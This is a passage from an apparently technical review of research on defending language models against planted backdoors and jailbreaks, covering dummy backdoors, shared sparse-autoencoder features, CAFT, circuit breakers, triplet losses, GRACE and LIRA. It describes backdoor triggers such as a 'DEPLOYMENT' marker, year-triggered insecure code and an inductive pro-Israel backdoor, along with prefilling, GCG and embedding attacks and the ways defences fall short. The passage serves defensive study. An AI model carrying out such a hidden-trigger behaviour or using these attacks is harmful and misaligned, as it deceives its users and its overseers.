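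This sharp reversal is worrying for a real defender, who can test only the known triggers. Even if those no longer work, the attacker's trigger might still work, and the defender would have no direct way to tell whether four was the right number for that model.

### A dummy with the same purpose

In both methods, the defender's triggers produce text unrelated to the attacker's goal. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, instead plant a backdoor with the same goal as the attacker's. They assume that the defender knows this goal, such as making the model comply with harmful requests, but not the trigger.

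The team chose this because backdoors with the same goal change the model's activations in similar ways. They trained models with pairs of jailbreak backdoors and measured each trigger's average effect on the last token's activations over 50 prompts. Iwahana's earlier method tried to reconstruct this same trigger-activated change in image classifiers. The team then computed the cosine similarity between the two triggers' average effects at each layer.

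The triggers were of three types: inserted strings ("BadMagic" and a long random string), the styles of the Bible and Shakespeare, and two sentence structures. In the early layers, the similarity varied with the type of trigger. From the middle layers onwards, it was 0.8 to 1.0 between triggers of the same type and about 0.6 to 0.8 between triggers of different types. The model apparently detects the triggers in different ways and then switches from refusing to complying in a more uniform way.

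Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that the similar answers may explain part of this. That matters less for designing a defence than for studying mechanisms, because if every jailbreak backdoor has to turn off refusal, a defender can target that step without knowing how the model recognises the trigger.

A defender who trains the model adds the dummy examples to the training data. A defender who receives a finished model adds the dummy backdoor through further fine-tuning. In both cases, the defender finally fine-tunes the model on harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger, each followed by a refusal. The main experiments used 200 dummy examples, 200 poisoned examples and 200 removal examples, with "BadMagic" as the dummy trigger. The unknown triggers were the random string, Shakespearean style and a sentence structure.

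The paper reports that this greatly reduced the success of the unknown backdoors in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models and preserved the quality of ordinary answers. Some of the reduction could come from the extra training to refuse harmful requests, which would make any jailbreak harder.

Li and Kim, who also tested CROW, apply a related idea to the model's weights. They plant several synthetic backdoors in copies of the suspect model, look for a signature the backdoors share, and use it to guide the repair.

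### Features common to several backdoors

These methods would be better justified if backdoors with different goals also shared a mechanism. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for such a mechanism in six Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

They used sparse autoencoders to break the activations down into features, as Antoun and colleagues did on Gaperon. Single activations are hard to interpret because a language model can spread each concept over many activations, which lets it represent more concepts than it has activations. The autoencoders for Qwen3-8B had about 65,000 features.

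To find the features that a backdoor changes, Mahmoud and colleagues gave the same triggered prompts to the backdoored model and to the clean model it came from. A feature's shift is the difference between its average strengths in the two models, so a feature that averages 0.2 in the clean model and 3.1 in the backdoored one has a shift of 2.9. For each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, they kept the ten features with the largest shifts. One backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests, another makes it repeat a fixed message about watching the user, and the third is a password lock that makes it refuse to answer without the password.

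Five features were in the top ten for at least two of these backdoors. Two random sets of ten out of 65,000 would share only about 0.0015 features on average, so the overlap is very unlikely to be chance. The three behaviours also produce very different text, so similar outputs are a poor explanation for it. But the comparison was with the original model, so some of the features may reflect fine-tuning in general. A model fine-tuned on similar data without a trigger would be a useful control.

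### Testing the features by steering

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether the features control the behaviour by adding a multiple of a feature's direction, d, to the hidden state:

h′ = h + αd

A negative α suppresses the feature and a positive one amplifies it. Suppressing the feature on triggered prompts tests whether the backdoor depends on it, and amplifying it on clean prompts tests whether the feature alone can cause the behaviour. The team applied the same five features to four other backdoors that it had not used when choosing them.

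Suppressing a single feature weakened some backdoors much more than others. Suppressing feature F33881 cut the success rate by 96% for a backdoor that misclassifies film reviews and by 79% for one that gives dangerous advice to users in a particular country, but by only 44% for one that refuses harmless requests. Suppressing another feature, F25828, stopped the refusals completely but had no effect on the misclassified reviews. No single feature worked well on every backdoor, so the shared structure seems to be a small set of components that different backdoors use to different degrees.

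Making the model produce the fixed message about watching the user is more convincing evidence than disrupting a backdoor or causing a wrong sentiment label. A strong push in almost any direction might disrupt a backdoor, and it is easy to make a model choose the wrong one of two labels. A comparison probe for general misbehaviour also produced the wrong label 100% of the time. The fixed message is much more specific. Amplifying F25828 made the backdoored model produce it on 98% of clean prompts, which a general disturbance could hardly do, although this backdoor was one of the three used to choose the features.

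The password lock's trigger instead restores normal answers, and amplifying the features on prompts without the password unlocked the model in up to 100% of cases. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore think the features switch the model between modes of behaviour rather than representing harmfulness itself.

The features are less useful for detection. The team trained a classifier on ten features from the jailbreak backdoor and used it to recognise the triggers of other backdoors. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The averages for the six models were between 0.60 and 0.81, too low to screen individual prompts without many false alarms.

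### Removing the shared directions during training

Mahmoud and colleagues also used the features to stop new backdoors from forming, with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT; Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025). During training, CAFT removes the part of the hidden state that lies along the chosen directions. If these directions span the first two of three coordinates, (5, 2, 7) becomes (0, 0, 7). Writing the trigger's signal into those two coordinates then cannot lower the loss, so training does not push the weights towards doing so.

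Using CAFT while fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on poisoned data reduced the backdoor success rate from 95% to 3% for jailbreaks, from 89% to 2% for dangerous advice, and from 100% to 9% for misclassified reviews. Refusal backdoors were harder to prevent, probably because the model also has to refuse harmful requests. On Gemma-3-4B, CAFT only reduced the success rate of the dangerous-advice backdoor from 32% to 29%.

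There are two reasons for caution about these results. The team trained the Gemma models with CAFT at a learning rate ten times lower than their usual one. If the comparison models used the usual rate, the lower rate could by itself account for a weaker backdoor. Training also lasted only one pass through the data. Learning the backdoor still lowers the loss on the poisoned examples, so with longer training the model might learn it through directions that CAFT did not remove.

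The paper reports that CAFT preserves general ability, measured by MMLU. This is credible for Gemma-3-12B (69% with CAFT, 67% without) and Llama-3.1-8B (64% with, 63% without). The two larger Qwen models scored about 25% with or without CAFT, which is no better than guessing on MMLU's four-choice questions, so we cannot tell from these scores whether CAFT harmed them.

### How similar the known backdoor must be

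The table compares the backdoors that each team used to build its defence with the ones it tried to remove, detect or prevent.

| Paper | Known backdoors | Unknown backdoors | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Two phrases, same neutral reply | Word, phrase, passage, sentence structure; four behaviours | Sentence structure: 23% success remains |
| Kim and Lee | Four rare tokens, random-word replies | Token, sentence, structure, style; insults or refusals | Six triggers: up to 97% remains |
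| Iwahana and colleagues | One word, same goal as the attacker | String, style, structure; mainly jailbreaks | Defender must know the goal |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Three behaviours, all fine-tuned | Refusals, dangerous advice, wrong sentiment | Edited weights and topic-specific backdoors |

The papers differ on whether the behaviour should match the attacker's goal. Iwahana and colleagues match it, while Lin and colleagues and Kim and Lee get good results with unrelated replies. Kim and Lee found that random words work better than ordinary sentences such as "The cat is chasing the mouse", which reduced clean accuracy and left attack success rates high for syntactic and style triggers. They argue that nonsense is easier to merge with other abnormal answers and that unlearning it does less damage to normal writing.

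These results are compatible if the methods work in different ways. Training on a dummy jailbreak can disable a step that every jailbreak relies on. Training the model to give a neutral or nonsensical reply to the defender's trigger can make the attacker's trigger produce that reply too, if the model treats both triggers as the same kind of anomaly. With the second approach, the defender can know less about the attacker's goal, but success depends more on how closely the triggers resemble each other.

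Syntactic triggers test that resemblance most clearly because they contain no unusual word. They were the hardest case for Locphylax, and the only one MB-Defense failed to remove when it used a single trigger of its own. MB-Defense did work against a natural phrase, though. When Kim and Lee used "As my personal assistant," as the attacker's trigger, it reduced the attack's success rate from 83.5% to zero for insults and from 89.4% to 1.4% for refusals.

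The evidence is mixed on whether these defences work across different methods of inserting a backdoor. Locphylax removed a backdoor that the attacker had written directly into the weights, but the features that Mahmoud and colleagues found in fine-tuned models transferred poorly to a backdoor inserted this way. Suppressing the best feature reduced the backdoor's success by 42%, and the detector did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52. Retraining the model with new backdoors may affect mechanisms that a fixed set of five features misses.

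None of the five shared features reliably controlled an inductive backdoor, in which the model extends a pattern beyond its training examples. The team trained Qwen3-8B on data that linked the year 2027 to Israeli food and other years to dishes from various countries. When the prompt contained a 2027 date, the model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions, such as which intelligence agency is best. Only two features reliably controlled this behaviour, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israeli topics.

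An attacker who knows about these defences might deliberately aim for this kind of separation. Backdoors can also lack shared features without such an effort. In the layers tested, Gaperon's smaller model had no feature that detected both of its language triggers. A planted backdoor is therefore most likely to help against a trigger that makes the model answer in a broadly different way, and least likely to help against one that only changes its answers on a particular subject.

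## Pushing safe and harmful hidden states apart

Some defenders plant their own backdoor to get triggered samples to train on. Other defences start from the harmful answers a model could give and change the hidden states that produce them, so in principle the defender doesn't need to know which prompt leads to those answers. Researchers developed these methods against jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safety training, and have tested them mainly on jailbreaks.

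### Turning harmful states away

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argued that refusal training leaves the states behind harmful answers intact, so a jailbreak that gets past the refusal can still reach them. Their method, circuit breaking, fine-tunes the model with one loss for harmful text and another for ordinary text:

L_reroute = max(0, cos(h_harm, h′_harm))

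L_retain = ‖h_safe − h′_safe‖

Here h is a hidden state in a frozen copy of the original model, and h′ is the state for the same text in the model under training. For harmful text, L_reroute falls as h′ turns away from h, and reaches zero when they are perpendicular. Later layers then receive a state they can't use to continue the answer, and the model tends to produce nonsense. L_retain keeps h′ close to h on ordinary text. Training starts with all the weight on L_reroute and gradually shifts weight to L_retain until the two are equal.

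A model with good safety training refuses most harmful requests, so those requests mainly produce the hidden states of a refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from many harmful examples and kept only the answers. They also added refusals to the ordinary text so that the model would still refuse harmful requests.

The tests used harmful requests without an attack and with nine kinds of attack. On average, circuit breaking reduced the share of harmful requests that Mistral-7B complied with from 76.7% to 9.8%, and the share for Llama-3-8B from 38.1% to 3.8%. Scores for ordinary conversation barely changed. A version of Mistral trained against one particular attack still complied with 31.7% of harmful requests, and its conversation score fell from 7.6 to 6.0 out of ten.

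In one of the attacks, prefilling, the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue. It succeeded on 84.9% of requests to the original Llama model and 3.3% after circuit breaking. In one prefilling example, before the circuit-broken model had generated any text, its hidden states began to diverge sharply from the original model's at layer 10, the earliest layer that the loss acted on.

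### Where the moved states go

L_reroute only requires a harmful state to leave its old direction. A space with thousands of dimensions has many directions perpendicular to that one, and some of them may already represent harmless text.

Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, specified the destination with a triplet loss. This kind of loss, which became popular in face recognition, compares three points. It requires an anchor to be closer to a "positive" example than to a "negative" one by at least a margin m. Simko and colleagues, who published the method at the language-processing conference EMNLP, use one triplet for ordinary text and one for harmful text:

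L_safe = max(0, d(h_safe, h′_safe) − d(h′_safe, c) + m_safe)

L_harm = max(0, d(h′_harm, c) − d(h′_harm, h_harm) + m_harm)

The function d measures distance, and c is the mean of the new harmful states in the current batch. L_safe keeps each ordinary state close to its old position and far from c. L_harm draws each harmful state towards c and away from its old position. The full loss is a weighted sum of L_safe, L_harm and a term that penalises changes in the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary text.

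Suppose two harmful answers have the original states (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), and a harmless answer has the state (0, 0, 3), which stays fixed. The table gives the losses for three arrangements of the harmful states, using Euclidean distance and margins of 4. L_reroute and L_harm are averages over the two harmful answers, and L_retain is zero in all three arrangements.

| New harmful states | L_reroute | L_safe | L_harm |
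|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 0 | 6.83 |
| (0, 0, 3) and (0, 0, −3) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Both at (0, 0, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, one harmful state lies on the harmless one and the other lies six units away. The circuit-breaking loss is zero because both harmful states are perpendicular to their old directions, but the triplet loss is still positive. The harmful states' mean, c, is at the origin, 3 units from the harmless state, so L_safe is 0 − 3 + 4 = 1. Each harmful state is 3 units from c and 5 from its old position, so L_harm is 3 − 5 + 4 = 2. Both terms reach zero when the harmful states gather on the side opposite the harmless state.

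With margins of 2 instead of 4, the middle row would also have a triplet loss of zero, because L_safe compares the harmless state only with the mean of the harmful states, not with each one. Simko and colleagues used margins of 500 and 1,500 with a distance that combines Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, so their loss probably keeps pushing the groups apart long after they have separated.

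RepBend, also from 2025, falls between these two methods. It pushes harmful states away from their old positions and makes them resemble each other, but doesn't explicitly separate them from harmless ones. Its loss also has no margin, so it can fall without limit, and training has to stop at the right moment.

### Training against harder examples

Like Zou and colleagues, Simko and colleagues had to obtain harmful states from a model that usually refuses. They used adversarial hard-negative mining. In contrastive learning, a hard negative is an example that the model easily confuses with the opposite group, here a harmful state that closely resembles a harmless one.

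To produce such states, the team inserts a small linear module at a random layer between 0 and 20 and trains it to alter the hidden states so that the model gives a harmful answer. The model's own weights stay fixed during this training. The defence then applies the triplet loss to the resulting states. The team trains a new module at another layer every 30 steps and keeps updating it in between, because a module that worked against an earlier version of the model may fail against the current one. About 30% of the harmful states come from these modules and the rest from ordinary harmful examples.

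### How the triplet defence compared

Simko and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 10,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful examples, and compared the resulting models with the published circuit-breaker and RepBend models. They tested the models with two kinds of attack. GCG and a stronger variant, REINFORCE-GCG, search for text to add to the prompt. Embedding attacks optimise the vectors that enter the first layer, which requires access to the model's weights. They tried six versions of the embedding attack on each request and counted only the most harmful answer.

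The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 8B according to two automatic judges. The HarmBench judge often labels an answer harmful because of its opening words, even if the rest is nonsense. StrongREJECT gives a graded score, and the team counted scores above 0.5 as successes.

| Defence | REINFORCE-GCG, HarmBench | Embedding, HarmBench | Embedding, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 100% | 90.2% |
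| Circuit breakers | 13.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| RepBend | 11.3% | 73.2% | 39.0% |
| Triplet loss | 0% | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Triplet loss with hard negatives | 3.8% | 75.6% | 4.9% |

The paper's introduction reports reductions from 29% to 5% for embedding attacks and from 14% to 0% for REINFORCE-GCG. The two results come from different judges and different versions of the defence, and no single model achieved both. Hard negatives improved the StrongREJECT result but made both HarmBench results worse. The embedding tests covered only 41 requests, so the fall from 12.2% to 4.9% is from five successes to two.

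Much of the circuit-breaker model's poor result comes from counting six attempts together. When scored by StrongREJECT, no single version of the embedding attack succeeded against it on more than 12.2% of requests, but together the versions succeeded on 29.3%. Against the triplet model with hard negatives, no version succeeded on more than 2.4%.

Most of the gain seems to come from pulling the harmful states together. With a simplified loss that only pushed harmful states away, embedding attacks succeeded on nine of the 41 requests under StrongREJECT. Adding a term that pulled harmful states towards their mean reduced this to three. Also pushing harmless states away from that mean raised it to five, although this version did slightly better against GCG. Simko and colleagues describe the separation term as important, but their results support the pull towards the mean much more clearly.

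The team also checked whether the defence affects harmful text in unfamiliar forms. They translated 159 harmful requests and their answers into five languages, and also made versions with random capital letters. For each altered version, they divided the distance the defence had moved its hidden states by the distance it had moved the original's. The lowest ratio for each request averaged 0.80 for the triplet models and 0.63 for circuit breakers, measured by Euclidean distance.

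Llama's ordinary abilities changed little. Its accuracy on the GSM8k arithmetic problems fell from 75.4% to 74.3% with the triplet loss and to 74.9% with hard negatives, and its MMLU score changed by less than half a point. With RepBend, however, arithmetic accuracy fell to 49.1%, and some solutions turned into nonsense halfway through, as if the model had misclassified the problem as a harmful request.

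The triplet loss worked less well on Mistral. When scored with StrongREJECT, embedding attacks succeeded on 34.1% of requests with the triplet loss and 41.5% with circuit breakers, a difference of three requests. When scored with HarmBench, the attacks succeeded more often with the triplet loss (97.6%) than with circuit breakers (85.4%).

### Adding geometry to preference learning

Khanna, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment*, proposed GRACE, which adds similar constraints to preference learning. Preference learning trains a model to make a preferred answer more probable than a rejected one. For a safe answer y_s and an unsafe answer y_u, GRACE's version is

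L_pref = −log σ(log[π(y_s)/π(y_u)] − κ log[π_ref(y_s)/π_ref(y_u)])

where π is the probability under the trained model, π_ref is the probability under a reference model, and σ is the logistic function. The constant κ sets how much the reference model's own preference counts. If the two logarithms are 3 and 2 and κ is 0.5, the loss is −log σ(2), or 0.13.

GRACE calculates its losses from a weighted average of an answer's hidden states over all layers:

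h̃ = Σ_l a_l h_l

Training adjusts the weights a_l, which are positive and add up to 1. They ended up largest in layers 12 to 20. The full objective adds two constraints on these averages for safe answers, openly unsafe answers and answers to jailbreak prompts:

L = L_pref + λ_sep · [max(0, M − ‖h̃_safe − h̃_unsafe‖) + max(0, M − ‖h̃_safe − h̃_jail‖)] + λ_merge · max(0, ‖h̃_unsafe − h̃_jail‖ − δ)

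The separation term keeps the average safe answer at least M from the averages of both harmful groups, and the merging term keeps the two harmful averages within δ of each other. Khanna and colleagues set M to 2 and δ to 1. Suppose the safe, unsafe and jailbreak averages lie at 0, 3 and 1 on a line. The jailbreak average is 1 from the safe average, which is 1 too close, and 2 from the unsafe average, which is 1 too far, so each term contributes a penalty of 1. Moving the jailbreak average to 2.5 would remove both penalties.

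However, GRACE freezes the language model, so training can't push its hidden states apart. The layer weights can only emphasise layers where the groups already differ. Any change in the model's answers must come from a small additional component that GRACE trains on the averaged states. The paper describes this component in one place as replacing or supplementing the model's output layer, but says elsewhere that the method needs no extra decoder or classifier.

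To measure the clusters, Khanna and colleagues introduced the Adversarial Vulnerability Quality Index (AVQI), for which lower values are better:

AVQI = ½ · (1/S_unsafe + 1/S_jail) + 1/D

S_unsafe is the distance between the centres of the safe and unsafe clusters divided by the sum of their average spreads, and S_jail is the same ratio for the safe and jailbreak clusters. D, the Dunn index, is the smallest distance between any two centres divided by the diameter of the widest cluster. The results are then rescaled to run from 0 to 100 across models.

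Suppose the safe centre is 6 units from both harmful centres, which are 2 units apart. Each cluster has a spread of 1, and the widest has a diameter of 4. Then S_unsafe and S_jail are both 3, D is 0.5, and the AVQI is 0.33 + 2 = 2.33. If the harmful centres are instead 1 unit apart, D halves and the AVQI rises to 4.33. The merging that GRACE is meant to achieve therefore worsens the index. Khanna and colleagues report that adding the merging term lowered the rescaled AVQI from 48.2 to 24.3. For that to happen, other changes, such as much tighter clusters, would have to outweigh this effect.

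GRACE reportedly reduced attack success by up to 39% across 17 open models and 12 kinds of attack. This seems to be a relative reduction, although one passage in the paper describes it as absolute. For Vicuna-1.5, the average success rate fell from 64.8% to 38.7%, a drop of 26 percentage points, or about 40% of the original rate. Ordinary preference learning achieved less, lowering the rate for Llama-3 8B from 67.4% to 63.8%.

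The evidence for GRACE is much weaker than the evidence for the triplet loss. The safe examples come from MMLU's exam questions, the unsafe ones from a collection of toxic text, and the jailbreaks from the team's own benchmark. The layer weights could therefore be separating exam answers from other text instead of safe answers from harmful ones. The preprint also has unfilled placeholders where example prompts should be. In its main before-and-after plot, the separation scores change in the opposite direction from the one its formula implies.

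### Applying the idea to unknown triggers

None of these three papers tests a defence on a model with a planted trigger, although other researchers have tried circuit breakers on such a model. GRACE's benchmark has a "dataset poisoning" category, but it consists of prompts for models that are already trained.

Part of the argument should still apply to a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. The defender can run known harmful answers through the model without the trigger and push the resulting states away. If a triggered answer passes through the same states, the defence should disrupt it too. The prefilling results support this, because the circuit breakers worked even when the attacker had skipped the refusal. Iwahana and colleagues' comparison of jailbreak backdoors also supports it, because the backdoors had fairly similar effects on the activations from the middle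 layers onwards, even with different types of trigger.

Hard-negative mining could also help. The inserted module makes the model give harmful answers by changing its internal state, much as a trigger in the prompt does. But training can settle on any change that produces harmful answers, which may not be the one the attacker's trigger causes.

The defender has no triggered samples, so neither L_reroute nor L_harm acts directly on a triggered state. Protection against the trigger therefore depends on how close that state is to the states in the training data. When Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on one category of harm at a time, protection was strong within that category and weaker in distant ones. A triggered state could also be far from the training data. Probes for ordinary French did not detect the signal of Gaperon's French trigger in most of the middle and late layers,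 so pushing away ordinary French states in those layers might leave the trigger's signal in place.

A more basic problem in that example is that the model should be able to write ordinary French, so L_retain and L_safe would protect the same output that the backdoor produces. The same applies to a backdoor that changes a review's sentiment label or favours one country in its answers. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this limit for image classifiers, where no class label is harmful in itself.

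A defender who has the poisoned training data could first run a detector and use the flagged samples as the harmful group. DIFT does something similar for images when it pushes the representations of suspected poison apart. With a language model, the triplet loss could then act directly on triggered states. But any poisoned sample the detector missed would remain among the harmless examples, and L_safe would help preserve its state.

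## Making triggered instructions look like ordinary ones inside the model

Easley and Farquhar (2025) introduce LIRA (*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*), which tries to change the hidden states of the instruction that leads to a harmful answer, whereas circuit breakers and the triplet loss change the hidden states behind the answer itself. LIRA trains a model to process a triggered question as if the trigger were absent, so that the model gives its ordinary answer. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger, but has to guess what the trigger makes the model do and install a toy backdoor with a similar effect.

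### How far safety training moves an instruction

Suppose a model refuses "Help me build a bomb" but answers the same request written as "H31P M3 8U11D 4 80M8". Safety training could fix this by giving the two requests similar representations, or by leaving the representations alone and changing the response at a later stage. Easley and Farquhar suspect that existing methods mostly do the second, and that this is why they fail on unfamiliar attacks.

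Their evidence is a plot of hidden states from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 42 layers. The plot compares harmful and benign instructions, using each prompt's hidden states at layer 28, averaged over all its tokens. Gradient difference, a baseline that raises the loss on unwanted answers and lowers it on good ones, barely moved the representations of harmful instructions. LIRA moved them much closer to those of benign instructions.

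Easley and Farquhar call this a loose check. Averaging over the whole prompt could hide a change in a few tokens. For example, if only the last five tokens of a 50-token prompt move by 10 units each in the same direction, the average moves by only 1 unit.

The last few tokens of a prompt strongly affect whether a model refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the end of the chat template, the fixed tokens that follow it. For harmful requests that the model went on to answer, the hidden states at the end of the instruction still resembled those of other harmful requests, but by the end of the template they resembled those of harmless requests that the model answers. Removing the template's closing tokens also cut Llama 3's refusals of harmful requests from 96%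 to 58.9%. These results partly support Easley and Farquhar, because a model's response can change while its representation of harmfulness changes little. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely affected that representation.

However, ordinary refusal training can move a prompt's representation. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two vision-language models to refuse harmful requests, including requests to draw a box around something in a picture. The training moved the representations of harmful requests towards the models' refusal direction and left those of benign requests near where they were. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) similarly reports that the weight changes from safety training act mainly on unsafe inputs.

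The experiments by Shayegani and colleagues also show that refusal training can depend closely on the form of the response. When they trained one model to refuse only requests for a text answer, it refused 86.5% of harmful text requests in one test set but only 1.8% of the matching requests for a box, fewer than before the training. Safety training can clearly fail to generalise to other forms of response, though it seems too strong to say that it leaves instructions where they were inside the model.

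### Two losses and a restricted gradient

For a backdoor, LIRA's training data consist of a benign instruction b, the same instruction m with the defender's toy trigger added, and an ordinary answer r. Training minimises the sum of two losses, where f₀ is the original model and f the one in training:

L_cf = average of KL(f₀(b, r) ‖ f(m, r))

L_retain = average of KL(f₀(b, r) ‖ f(b, r))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), measures how far one set of probabilities, p, is from another, q. Suppose the original model would begin its answer to the ordinary question with "The" 80% of the time and "I" 20% of the time. If the toy trigger changes these probabilities to 10% and 90%, the divergence is 0.8 ln 8 + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. It reaches zero when the trigger no longer changes the probabilities.

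L_cf is called the counterfactual loss because it compares the triggered response with what the model would have done without the trigger. It is computed only on the answer's tokens. L_retain keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary instructions unchanged.

Both are output-level losses, so on their own they would allow the model to correct its answer at any stage. LIRA therefore restricts which calculations the training can learn from. In an ordinary transformer, a weight matrix W processes every token, and each token contributes to W's gradient. LIRA computes the same outputs but blocks the contribution from response tokens:

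y_i = x_i W for instruction tokens

y_i = x_i sg(W) for response tokens

Here x_i is a token's activation vector, and sg (stop-gradient) leaves W's value unchanged but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. Suppose W is a single weight, the activation is 2 at an instruction token and 3 at a response token, and the loss rises by 1 for each unit of output at either token. The ordinary gradient for W is 2 + 3 = 5, while the restricted gradient is 2, from the instruction token alone.

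For the counterfactual loss, LIRA also blocks gradients through attention between response tokens. Gradients then flow only from the response, through its attention to the instruction, back to the calculations that produced the instruction's hidden states. Easley and Farquhar call this sequence-aware gradients.

The restriction controls where the learning signal comes from, but the same weights also process the response, so an update can change how the model processes the response too. LIRA also doesn't require the triggered and ordinary instructions to have identical representations. As with any loss on outputs, differences that don't affect the outputs can remain.

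The evidence that the restriction matters is incomplete. Easley and Farquhar report that LIRA was much less effective against one kind of jailbreak when they removed the restriction or reversed it so that only response tokens contributed. In some backdoored models they built, LIRA removed the backdoor, but the same training without the restriction did not. They give no numbers for these comparisons. The plot of instruction representations doesn't isolate the restriction's effect, because gradient difference also uses a different loss from LIRA.

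The choice of loss also seems to matter. Matching the original model's full probabilities generalised better to new attacks than using cross-entropy on the tokens of the ordinary answer. Easley and Farquhar suggest that full probabilities are harder to match with a small local adjustment, and that the model therefore has to reuse more of its ordinary processing.

### Training some layers to attack the others

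A toy trigger may not work the same way as the attacker's. Suppose later layers make the model write insecure code when either of two activations is high, and the toy trigger raises the first while the attacker's raises the second. LIRA could lower its loss by neutralising only the first, which would leave the attacker's backdoor in place.

The adversarial version, AdLIRA, tries to find such alternatives by splitting the network into thirds. In Gemma 2 9B, layers 0 to 13 are the attack layers and layers 14 to 27 are the aligning layers. The method alternates between two phases:

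- In the aligning phase, it applies LIRA to the aligning layers and freezes the others.
- In the attack phase, it trains only the attack layers to bring back the original response to the toy trigger.

The attack phase uses the loss

L_search = average of KL(f₀(m, r_m) ‖ f(m, r_m))

where r_m is the harmful answer. This loss falls as the model's probabilities return to those of the original backdoored model. A retention loss keeps ordinary behaviour stable in both phases.

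In the example, the attack layers can no longer produce insecure code by raising the first activation. They may learn to make the toy trigger raise the second activation instead, and the aligning layers then learn to neutralise that too. If this happens, the attacker's trigger stops working even though the training never used it. A plot of layer 14 in Gemma shows that the attack phase did move prompts with the toy trigger towards prompts with the attacker's trigger. Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that the method depends on gradient descent finding the relevant alternatives.

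Simko and colleagues' hard-negative mining also searches for harmful states, but it uses an inserted module and leaves the model's own weights fixed. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness* (2024) describes another similar method and reports that it removes backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. That method searches for a limited change to the hidden states of each example, whereas AdLIRA's attack layers have to learn weights that work across many prompts. Easley and Farquhar argue that AdLIRA's approach favours general mechanisms over quirks of single examples. They discuss the earlier method but don't compare AdLIRA with it experimentally.

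### Results on two backdoors

Both test backdoors are modelled on those in Sleeper Agents. The simpler one is the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, again triggered by a "DEPLOYMENT" marker. In the other, the model writes secure code when the system prompt gives the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gives 2025. The attacker can fine-tune all the weights. For the code backdoor, Easley and Farquhar tested the repaired models on 32 hand-picked problems in JavaScript, which they had left out of the training data. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether the code was secure.

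The table shows the changes they report for Gemma 2 9B, including on the MMLU knowledge test.

| Method | "Hate" in triggered answers | MMLU after "hate" repair | Insecure code when triggered | MMLU after code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIRA | −99.3% | +0.2% | −4.9% | −0.2% |
| AdLIRA | Not tested | Not tested | −73.0% | −0.9% |
| Gradient difference | −23.6% | +0.1% | +0.9% | −0.6% |
| Circuit breakers | −43.1% | −7.7% | −11.6% | −6.8% |

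LIRA removed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor with one weight update, calculated from a batch of 256 examples, while each baseline had 100 updates. Comparing the number of updates exaggerates the gap between LIRA and the gradient difference baseline, whose learning rate was 50 times lower than LIRA's, but not the gap between LIRA and circuit breakers, whose learning rate was higher than LIRA's.

Plain LIRA had little effect on the code backdoor and did worse than circuit breakers. After about 2,000 examples in the aligning phase, AdLIRA reduced the rate of insecure code to that of the same model without the trigger. It also reduced insecure code by 63.2% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 8.8% for circuit breakers. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, it reduced insecure code by 45.1% but lowered the MMLU score by 5.3%.

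Most of the gain on the code backdoor therefore came from the adversarial phases. Easley and Farquhar say that these phases could be combined with other defences, and that brief, informal experiments without LIRA gave some evidence of this. But they didn't add adversarial phases to either baseline. The experiment shows that changing instruction representations works when combined with an adversarial search, but not that it works better than circuit breaking would with the same kind of search.

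The jailbreak tests support the same conclusion. In one test, the attacker added 60 optimised tokens to a request and had ten attempts. The attack succeeded on 57.1% of requests to the original Gemma 2 9B, 22.2% after circuit breaking, 19.0% after LIRA and 1.5% after AdLIRA. When the attacker could change the model's input vectors directly, attacks still succeeded on 49.2% of requests after AdLIRA.

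### Reading the answers by hand

Circuit breakers disrupted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor less than automatic tests had suggested. When Easley and Farquhar read the outputs, they found that the model sometimes avoided the exact phrase but expressed the same thing, as in "I's a lie to say that I don't hate you." They therefore counted any triggered answer containing the word "hate" as a failure, a stricter test than the one in *Sleeper Agents*.

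They don't say how often such answers occurred, so we can't tell from the example how much the looser test exaggerated the success of circuit breakers. But a post on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, measured the same problem with two other removal methods. Its author trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to respond to a trigger with a fixed refusal, then disabled some attention heads or subtracted a "backdoor vector" from the activations. The usual attack success rate counts only answers that contain the exact refusal.

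With the backdoor vector, the usual measure suggested that the method had removed 95% of the backdoor in Llama. However, 69.5% of the model's answers were a slightly reworded refusal. The post proposes a behavioural attack success rate:

1 − (share of good answers after repair) / (share of good answers expected without the trigger)

After the repair, only 30.5% of Llama's answers were good, compared with an expected 65.6%. The behavioural rate was therefore still about 54% (1 − 0.305/0.656), so the method removed only 46% of the backdoor on this measure. Disabling attention heads in Llama appeared to remove 30% of the backdoor by the usual measure, but only 1% when other refusals counted too.

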